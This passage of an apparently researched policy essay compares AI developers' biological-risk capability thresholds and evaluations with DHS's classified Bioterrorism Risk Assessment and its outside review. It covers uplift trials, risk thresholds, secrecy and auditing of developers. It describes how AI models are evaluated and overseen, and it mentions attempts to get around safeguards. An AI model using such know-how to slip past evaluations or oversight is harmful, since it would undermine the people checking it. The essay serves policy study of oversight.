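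The wording of OpenAI's upper threshold can be traced to bioterrorism policy. OpenAI's example of a highly dangerous threat is one comparable to a new "Class A" agent of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC's Category A covers organisms that spread easily or kill many of those infected, and that need special preparation by health officials. The National Academies used the CDC's categories to list the 28 agents in the BTRA. OpenAI took this standard from the CDC, not from DHS, and it measures how dangerous an agent is, not how likely anyone is to use it.

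No comparable evidence connects the thresholds themselves to material threat determinations, but the reasoning is similar. In both cases, decision-makers ask whether serious harm is plausible without considering how likely anyone is to attempt it.

### When a developer cannot rule it out

Several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early warning or that they could not exclude the possibility that it had crossed a threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The decisions on biology went as follows:

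- In May 2025 Anthropic declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold. It called the decision provisional and precautionary. People who had the model's help had scored 1.82 times as high in a trial as those who did not, and Anthropic could not rule out that the model was over the line. It kept the classification for later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in April 2026.
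- In August 2025 OpenAI said that it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High threshold, but treated the model as if it did. It did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.
- In November 2025 Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold.

Anthropic and OpenAI thus reversed the usual burden of proof. In the trials described earlier, small samples tended to show no significant difference, which readers could take as reassurance. When a developer has to show that a model is safe, the same small sample leads to stronger safeguards. This gives developers a reason to pay for larger trials, since better evidence is the only honest way to avoid the safeguards.

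The rule also makes the decision less informative. An outsider who learns that a model is "treated as High" cannot tell whether it would help a novice a great deal or not at all. A material threat determination has the same limitation, because analysts may call an attack plausible either because they expect it or because they cannot rule it out.

Anthropic has not applied the same caution to its upper threshold. It wrote in April 2026 that if one takes the wording "at face value", Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" give significant help to people working on new chemical and biological weapons. It nevertheless decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, arguing that a literal reading does not match the risks the policy is about, and said it would probably revise the text. Anthropic may be right that the wording is poor, but a developer that interprets its own threshold after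 seeing the results can reach whichever decision it prefers, and readers cannot tell whether it has done so.

Anthropic's current policy leaves much room for such interpretation. Earlier versions named the tests that would show a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.2 instead calls for a "compelling argument" that the model does not significantly increase the chance that individuals or small teams will cause catastrophic harm. The argument appears in the report that accompanies each model. This resembles a determination by the Secretary, who also weighs the evidence without a fixed formula. Unlike the Secretary, however, the developer sells what it is assessing. If it declares a threshold crossed, it must pay for the safeguards itself and may lose customers, whereas a determination by the Secretary makes public money available.

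A missing threshold matters as much as a badly worded one. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version mentioned the danger but left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview that April, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in only two of ten but triggered OpenAI's cyber safeguards, while Mythos Preview triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could still take precautions outside the policy. Similarly, HHS was free to prepare for nerve agents in 2009, but BioShield's formal procedure did not apply to them.

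### How much risk is too much

A capability threshold is meant to stand in for a limit on risk, but developers have mostly not said what the limit is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold by what they measure:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computing used in training. President Biden's 2023 order set one at 10²⁶ operations for reports to the government, and the European Union uses 10²⁵.
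- A capability threshold describes what the model can do.
- A risk threshold gives a probability and a severity of harm that nobody should exceed.

Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk unacceptable if its yearly chance of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in 1,000,000. Between those figures, operators in many industries must reduce the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

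Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are better in principle but that nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough to rely on them. They recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model possible attacks to work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and make its everyday decisions by testing for those capabilities. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similarly indirect way when they write rules for power plants.

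Suppose a novice who attempts a biological attack has a 1% chance of success without AI, and the government decides that AI may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful attack. The acceptable chance of success for each attempt with AI then depends on how often novices try.

| How often a novice attempts an attack | Highest acceptable chance of success with AI | Uplift at which safeguards are needed |
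|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 1.1% | 1.1 times |
| Once in 100 years | 2% | 2 times |
| Once in 1,000 years | 11% | 11 times |

The limit on risk is the same in every row. A company that sets its capability threshold at a doubling of success, without a view on how often people try, has in effect chosen the middle row. Koessler and colleagues found that companies focused on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. They warned that this could make thresholds too strict, but the first row shows that it could also make them too lax.

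A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. It also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge both effects and do not want companies to follow any limit mechanically. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk the public should bear. Probably the strongest argument for stating a number, even a poor one, is that citizens can object to a chance of 1 in 10,000 far more easily than to the word "meaningful".

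American state laws have begun to put figures on the harm AI could cause. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, deal with risks that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures are closer to the "consequence" in a material threat assessment than to a risk threshold, because they don't include a probability.

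### Why biology has no numerical floor

Anterola and colleagues used SaferAI's six-step method to try to turn the developers' words into a common minimum that an outside auditor could check. They partly succeeded for cyberattacks, where analysts have breach reports and estimates of yearly losses, and testers can run a model against a simulated company network. Their proposed minimum requires a developer to add safeguards when its model completes all 32 steps of the simulated attack at least once within a set computing budget. They say that many of the other numbers in their cyber model are their own guesses.

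For biology, they found the evidence too weak to set any floor. They divided an attack into six stages, from planning to escaping detection, and found no test that met all three of their conditions: models had not already reached its maximum score, several organisations accepted it, and it covered the whole attack.

- OpenAI's long written questions about biological threats, which Gryphon Scientific helped to write, no longer separate one model from another because the best models score so highly.
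- On SecureBio's virology test, the best models score about 52% against about 22% for human experts. There is still room for improvement, but the test covers only one stage.
- Anthropic's trials with experts cover most of the attack. Only Anthropic runs them, however, and nobody outside can repeat them.

They also lacked estimates of how much AI helps at each stage. Experts have produced such estimates for cybercrime, but no published study has produced estimates for biology that several companies accept. If one appears, JASON's objection will still apply, because nobody can check the estimates against real attacks.

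Anterola and colleagues described how a floor could work if the estimates existed. Experts would estimate a range for how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage, and a computer would combine these ranges in many simulations. The floor would apply if the model at least doubled the overall chance of success at the 90th percentile, meaning in at least a tenth of the simulations. "Cannot rule it out" would then mean at least a 10% chance of a doubling.

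Like the BTRA, the proposal does not show how large a risk is. Doubling an attack's chance of success would trigger the safeguards whether that chance started at one in a million or one in a hundred, although the second doubling adds 10,000 times as many successful attacks for the same number of attempts. DHS knew the number that would have shown the size of the risk and left it out. Anterola and colleagues do not have it, and they explicitly decline to estimate the number of attempts or the harm for biology. Either way, an official deciding how much a safeguard is worth does not have that number.

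They add a condition that the improvement must come mainly from the hardest stages, which are obtaining, preparing and delivering the agent. They reason that better planning makes little difference while those stages remain difficult. This does not follow for a floor defined as a ratio. Suppose, in a simplified two-stage attack, that a novice has a 45% chance of planning well and a 1% chance of delivering the agent, so the overall chance is 0.45%. If AI raises the chance of planning well to 90%, the overall chance doubles to 0.9%, although delivery is no easier. The difficulty of delivery keeps the absolute risk in this example from exceeding 1%, but it does not limit the ratio. An absolute limit, such as those Koessler and colleagues discuss, would account for this without the extra condition.

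Researchers can use the rest of the diagnosis to decide what to measure next. It also shows that developers agree less than they appear to. All three describe help for novices at the lower level, but Anthropic considers its own wording a poor guide to the risk, so using the same phrase would not lead the developers to the same decision.

Some parts of the proposal have documented sources in biosecurity. Anterola and colleagues adapted their types of attacker from Gryphon Scientific and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. They took the stages from OpenAI's description of how someone would create a biological threat and compared them with the same two sources. Gryphon's work also links several other AI assessments to biosecurity.

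### AI and the countermeasure system

In 2023 members of Congress proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, which would have required the HHS official responsible for preparedness and response to assess the threats to public health from advances in AI. That official's office also manages BioShield contracts, but the bill would not have made AI a material threat or allowed HHS to spend BioShield money on AI safeguards. Congress did not pass it.

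Under the 2004 Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security makes determinations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents. An AI model is not such an agent, so capability thresholds are only analogous to these determinations. The measures that follow also differ. BioShield pays for medicines that reduce the harm from an attack, while a developer tries to prevent the attack by limiting what its model will do or who may use it.

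AI could still affect the system through the agents themselves. After the nine determinations of 2006, HHS said it expected no more unless "technology advances" or a better understanding of the threats gave reason for them. If somebody used AI to design a new pathogen, DHS could assess it and the Secretary could issue a determination under the existing procedure. But that procedure deals with one known agent at a time, and HHS may need years to obtain a medicine afterwards. By 2009 HHS was also planning antibiotics that work against many bacteria, and general methods for developing a medicine quickly once a new disease appears. An official worried about unfamiliar agents has more reason to pay for those than to wait for the next determination.

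## Classified assessments and outside review

Few of the officials who used the BTRA could have checked it, because DHS had classified the report as secret. People who rely on an AI developer's decision that its model is safe to release have a similar problem, because the developer runs many of the tests itself and chooses which details to publish. The BTRA is better documented because DHS let an outside committee review it and then argued with the committee in public.

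### What the committee could read

The committee based its interim report on briefings it received in August 2006. DHS did not issue the full report on the assessment until October 1, according to the National Research Council.

The committee's access later improved a great deal, and it saw more of the classified assessment than most outsiders do. DHS says it supplied the full report, with almost 1,800 pages of appendices on a disc, and answered questions from two members in conference calls in the spring of 2007. The committee also interviewed the people who had built the model.

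The committee still could not reproduce the results, because DHS withheld the total by which it had divided each agent's risk. DHS replied that it had explained this step, and quoted the passage in which it scaled the risks to add up to 100 or 1. The passage explains the arithmetic, but reproducing the results also requires the original total.

DHS also limited the committee to reviewing the method, not the findings, as Okutani points out, and the committee treated the reliability of the data as outside its scope. It could object that DHS had asked experts for too many probabilities, but it did not set out to judge whether those probabilities were reliable.

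In its final report, the National Research Council committee asked DHS for a complete mathematical description of the model and the source of every input, in enough detail "for scientific peer review". It also complained that the software needed "tending by its creators" to produce a result.

DHS answered that it had documented much of what the committee claimed was missing:

| Subject | What the committee wrote in its draft | DHS's reply |
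|---|---|---|
| How the computer drew random values for the probabilities | The documents gave no detail of the design | An appendix explains the procedure and cites a published paper from 1987 |
| Risk curves, which show how likely attacks are to exceed each death toll | No analysis in the assessment used the full set of curves | They are the first figure in the results chapter and the basis for 83 pages on individual agents |
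| The simpler multi-criteria analysis | Three sentences | The assessment devoted 58 pages to it |
| Models of contaminated food, water and air | A few sentences | DHS gave an 87-slide briefing on its consequence models, with the mathematics in an appendix |

DHS cites specific pages or chapters for most of these disputed points, which suggests that the committee overlooked some of the material. Anyone with the assessment could settle such disputes quickly, but most readers don't have it and must decide which side to believe. DHS did attach excerpts from the appendices to its reply, including the pages on random sampling, so it could probably have published those pages earlier to let other statisticians check the method.

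### A security check that became an argument

Before the National Academies could publish the final report, DHS had to check it for classified material. Under the department's rules, the "technical originators" of the content do the first check, followed by security officials and senior leaders. The people responsible for the BTRA were therefore among the first to examine the criticism of it. The rule has a practical purpose, since the people who did the work know best which details are sensitive. But DHS staff also used the review to dispute the committee's science, and sent their objections to the National Academies along with the security findings.

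The outside review took a long time. Gregory Parnell, the committee's chairman, told Fox News (*Terrorism risk review outdated before release*) that the committee had needed a year for its five meetings, the National Academies six months for an internal review by ten people, and DHS another six months for its own review. While DHS still had the draft, Ralph Cicerone, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, received a letter dated May 21, 2008, that disputed a key recommendation. The Department of Homeland Security (2008) later published the letter with a defence of probabilistic methods that it had obtained from two risk analysts.

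In the draft report, the committee based its advice not to use the BTRA on four numbered recommendations, and DHS attacked them one by one. In the published summary, the committee based the same advice on all its recommendations and their supporting text. Whether or not DHS's objections prompted the change, the new wording is harder to refute because the committee no longer specified which faults were decisive.

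DHS let the committee publish a harshly critical report and posted it on the DHS website with its own 23-page rebuttal and 287 pages of supporting papers. This was unusually open for a dispute about a secret document, but readers still do not know what DHS asked the committee to remove on security grounds.

DHS was right that the ten reviewers would probably have missed errors in the committee's description of the BTRA, and this was its best point. They had no access to the classified assessment, so they could check the committee's reasoning but not that description. However, DHS had classified the assessment, and the same secrecy makes the department's corrections hard to verify.

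The committee's conclusions became public almost 32 months after the BTRA reached the White House. By then DHS had a new edition, and a DHS spokeswoman told Fox News that it already included several of the suggested changes. The review cost $450,000, about 9% of the programme's $4.9 million budget for 2006.

### The case for secrecy and its costs

DHS had two main reasons for classifying the assessment and some of the research that followed. The BTRA contained judgements by intelligence agencies about what terrorists wanted and could do, which might reveal how the agencies obtained their information. The research could also show attackers where the country was weak. Okutani describes a case in which researchers found a threat to the water supply that the government could reduce by changing a standard, such as a temperature setting. They told the Department of Agriculture, which could revise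 the standard without explaining why.

Scientists have resisted extending this argument to research in general. In a report on biological threats described in the Federation of American Scientists' *National Academy Views Biosecurity, Access to Information*, another National Research Council committee warned that restricting the flow of information would probably weaken security by hindering society's efforts to protect itself. The committee's argument is strongest for general biology, which doctors and vaccine developers need, and much weaker for a list of unguarded targets. The BTRA contained both kinds of material, along with some ordinary probability theory that was of little use to a terrorist.

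Secrecy also let mistakes last longer. Alan Washburn, the retired professor who reviewed the mathematics, was the first to tell DHS about the error in its formula for repeated attacks. He had not attended the committee's meetings or received the department's briefings. DHS mentioned this to cast doubt on his criticism, and it did rebut some of his other suspicions. But the error was real, and it was in the report when it reached the White House. Publishing the formula would have let many more outside experts check it.

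Officials who used the results had little way to judge their quality. James Petro, who received the assessment at the White House Homeland Security Council, told the committee that he was satisfied with it and found the relative rankings useful. He could judge well whether the format suited his work, but his satisfaction was weak evidence that the rankings were right, because a chart of relative risks looks just as convincing when the calculations contain a mistake.

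Parnell and colleagues wanted many government and private organisations to take part in the assessment, because their decisions affect how much harm an attack would do. A hospital manager without a clearance can hardly take part if the assumptions are secret. Okutani noted in 2007 that DHS had not tested its model against the activities of Aum Shinrikyo or the Rajneesh cult, which had contaminated salad bars in Oregon. Much of the evidence on both groups was public, so outsiders could have tried this test if they had had access to the model.

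### Checking a secret assessment

The BTRA's history contains several partial solutions. One is a panel of outsiders with security clearances, like the committee. Such a panel needs the right to publish its conclusions and the freedom to choose its questions. The Scientific and Technical Advisory Council, which Battelle created in 2007 to review the work at NBACC, had neither. Battelle ran both the laboratory and the council, and did not announce the council's members. They could voice concerns but had no authority to recommend changes.

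Another solution is to separate the method from the data. DHS did this for the committee in August 2006, when it used unclassified slides to explain the event tree and the consequence models but classified the briefing on the results. It could have published a similar account with invented numbers, so that statisticians could test the formulas without learning anything about real agents.

DHS may also have had a less sensitive version of the results. Okutani reports that analysts ran the model twice, once with information from intelligence agencies and experts and once assuming that terrorists could obtain every agent, to see how much that information affected the outcome. A summary of the second run would not have disclosed what the agencies knew, although DHS might still have objected to publishing a list of the deadliest agents.

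The US Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick was much more open in the 1980s. Its work on vaccines and treatments was unclassified, though the Army could still classify results that affected national security. Intelligence agencies kept their threat analyses secret. Foreign scientists worked at the institute, and American and Argentine researchers jointly developed a vaccine against Argentine haemorrhagic fever. Okutani doubts that other governments would have allowed trials of American drugs from a secret biodefence programme. Medical research is easier to publish than an assessment of targets, but the Army's division between open science and secret intelligence could work for both.

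Declassifying the BTRA's 1,800 pages of appendices would not have reduced the complexity that the National Academies criticised in 2010. A short model is easier for outsiders to review because they can work through all of it.

### What AI studies disclose

The early studies of chatbots and biological attack were mostly public, but some left out basic facts. According to Peppin and colleagues, Soice and colleagues listed the four chatbots they tested and OpenAI named GPT-4, but RAND did not name its models. Anthropic named Claude 3 but did not say who took part in its trial or how many people did.

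Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A list of dangerous questions with correct answers would help an attacker. Published questions also tend to end up in training data, so a new model can score well because it was trained on the answers. Neither is a reason to withhold the number of people in a trial.

The number of participants matters a great deal in interpreting a trial's result. Suppose a developer reports that people with its chatbot were 1.8 times as likely to complete a task as people without it (the figures here are invented). If 9 of 20 people succeeded with the chatbot and 5 of 20 without, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. If the same ratio came from 90 of 200 and 50 of 200, chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap. A company could publish these numbers without revealing how to do anything dangerous.

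RAND published its participants' scores, so other researchers could check its statistics. Without the names of the chatbots, however, they could not repeat the exercise with the same models or see whether later versions did better.

Governments withhold results too. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute published test results for five language models without naming them. Some of the models answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhDs, but the institute kept the more than 600 questions private. That October, President Biden told American agencies to plan classified evaluations, which could draw on knowledge that no company has. The developer could use the results to repair its model, but the public could not check the developer's account of what the government found.

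Independent researchers have described gaps in their access to information. The National Academies' committee on AI and biology had no access to classified information in 2025. Anterola and colleagues write that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues fear this weakens developers' incentive to be careful, because a company with lax rules can claim much the same commitments as a stricter one and nobody can prove otherwise.

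The pool of reviewers is also narrow. Peppin and colleagues found that papers on AI safety and the established research on managing biological risks seldom cite each other. Additional specialists from outside the few firms that run the trials would probably notice different mistakes, as Washburn did for DHS.

### Models that a stranger can rerun

Some assessors have published everything needed to repeat their calculations. Righetti did so with his online model of lone attackers. Anterola and colleagues did something similar in a paper on cybercrime, where they print their equations, list the source of each main figure, and describe the values they chose themselves as illustrations that others should replace.

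Anterola and colleagues, for example, put the yearly damage from cybercrime worldwide at $500 billion, citing an estimate with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, which they treat as a lower bound because many victims never report a crime. A sceptic who thinks the true figure is closer to the FBI's can enter it instead. If AI increases crime by the same percentage, the estimated extra damage then falls to about a thirtieth. Anyone can do this without a security clearance or the developer's permission, and see how much the result depends on the baseline.

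Anybody who reruns the risk model will also have trouble with the number that represents how a developer releases its AI model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the damage by this number, which they set to 1 for an AI model that the public can use through the company's servers, lower for one with restricted access, and possibly higher for one that anybody can download. They say their evidence is weakest for this number and hope for audited measurements of how well safeguards work. Developers have most of the evidence on safeguards, including records of attempts to get around them.

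A published model can be completely open and still rely on a guess about something the developer knows. For the BTRA, by contrast, DHS had the intelligence, but few people could check the calculation. An assessor could combine the two approaches by publishing the equations and letting an auditor insert the confidential figures and report the result.

### Who audits the developers

DHS had an interest in defending the BTRA, which it had paid for and presented to the White House, but it did not sell the pathogens it was assessing. An AI developer often assesses a product it wants to sell. It also decides how much to spend on the assessment, whom to hire and what to publish. DHS made some of the same choices, but it had commissioned a review from an institution that could publish unwelcome conclusions.

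Outside testers of AI models do not always have that freedom. The developers' industry body had a seat on the board that approved publication of Active Site's laboratory trial. As in the security review of the committee's report, somebody with a stake in the findings helped decide whether the public could see them. Both sets of findings were published. A better rule would let the interested party ask for the removal of specific dangerous details and have someone else decide.

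Written commitments are easier to find than outside checks. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies. According to a summary by Anterola and colleagues, nine policies had capability thresholds and nine specified how often to run tests. All twelve had some way of holding the company to account, but this can be an internal committee.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. If given access to that part of the work, these evaluators could see the full results of a biological trial, including those left out of the public report. They would also need to understand biology well enough to find faults in the work.

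Later that month President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An auditor might confirm that a company followed its own procedure for testing biological risk without checking whether the trial was large enough to detect anything. The review of the BTRA was valuable because the committee questioned the method itself.

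The European Union has stronger powers under its AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses. Peppin and colleagues note that the Act mentions biological risks among the "systemic risks" of such models, so these powers cover biology at least formally. The Commission would still need specialists who can judge a biological evaluation and a secure place for them to work. If it publishes their findings, it will also have to decide who checks the text for dangerous details and how long the company has to object.
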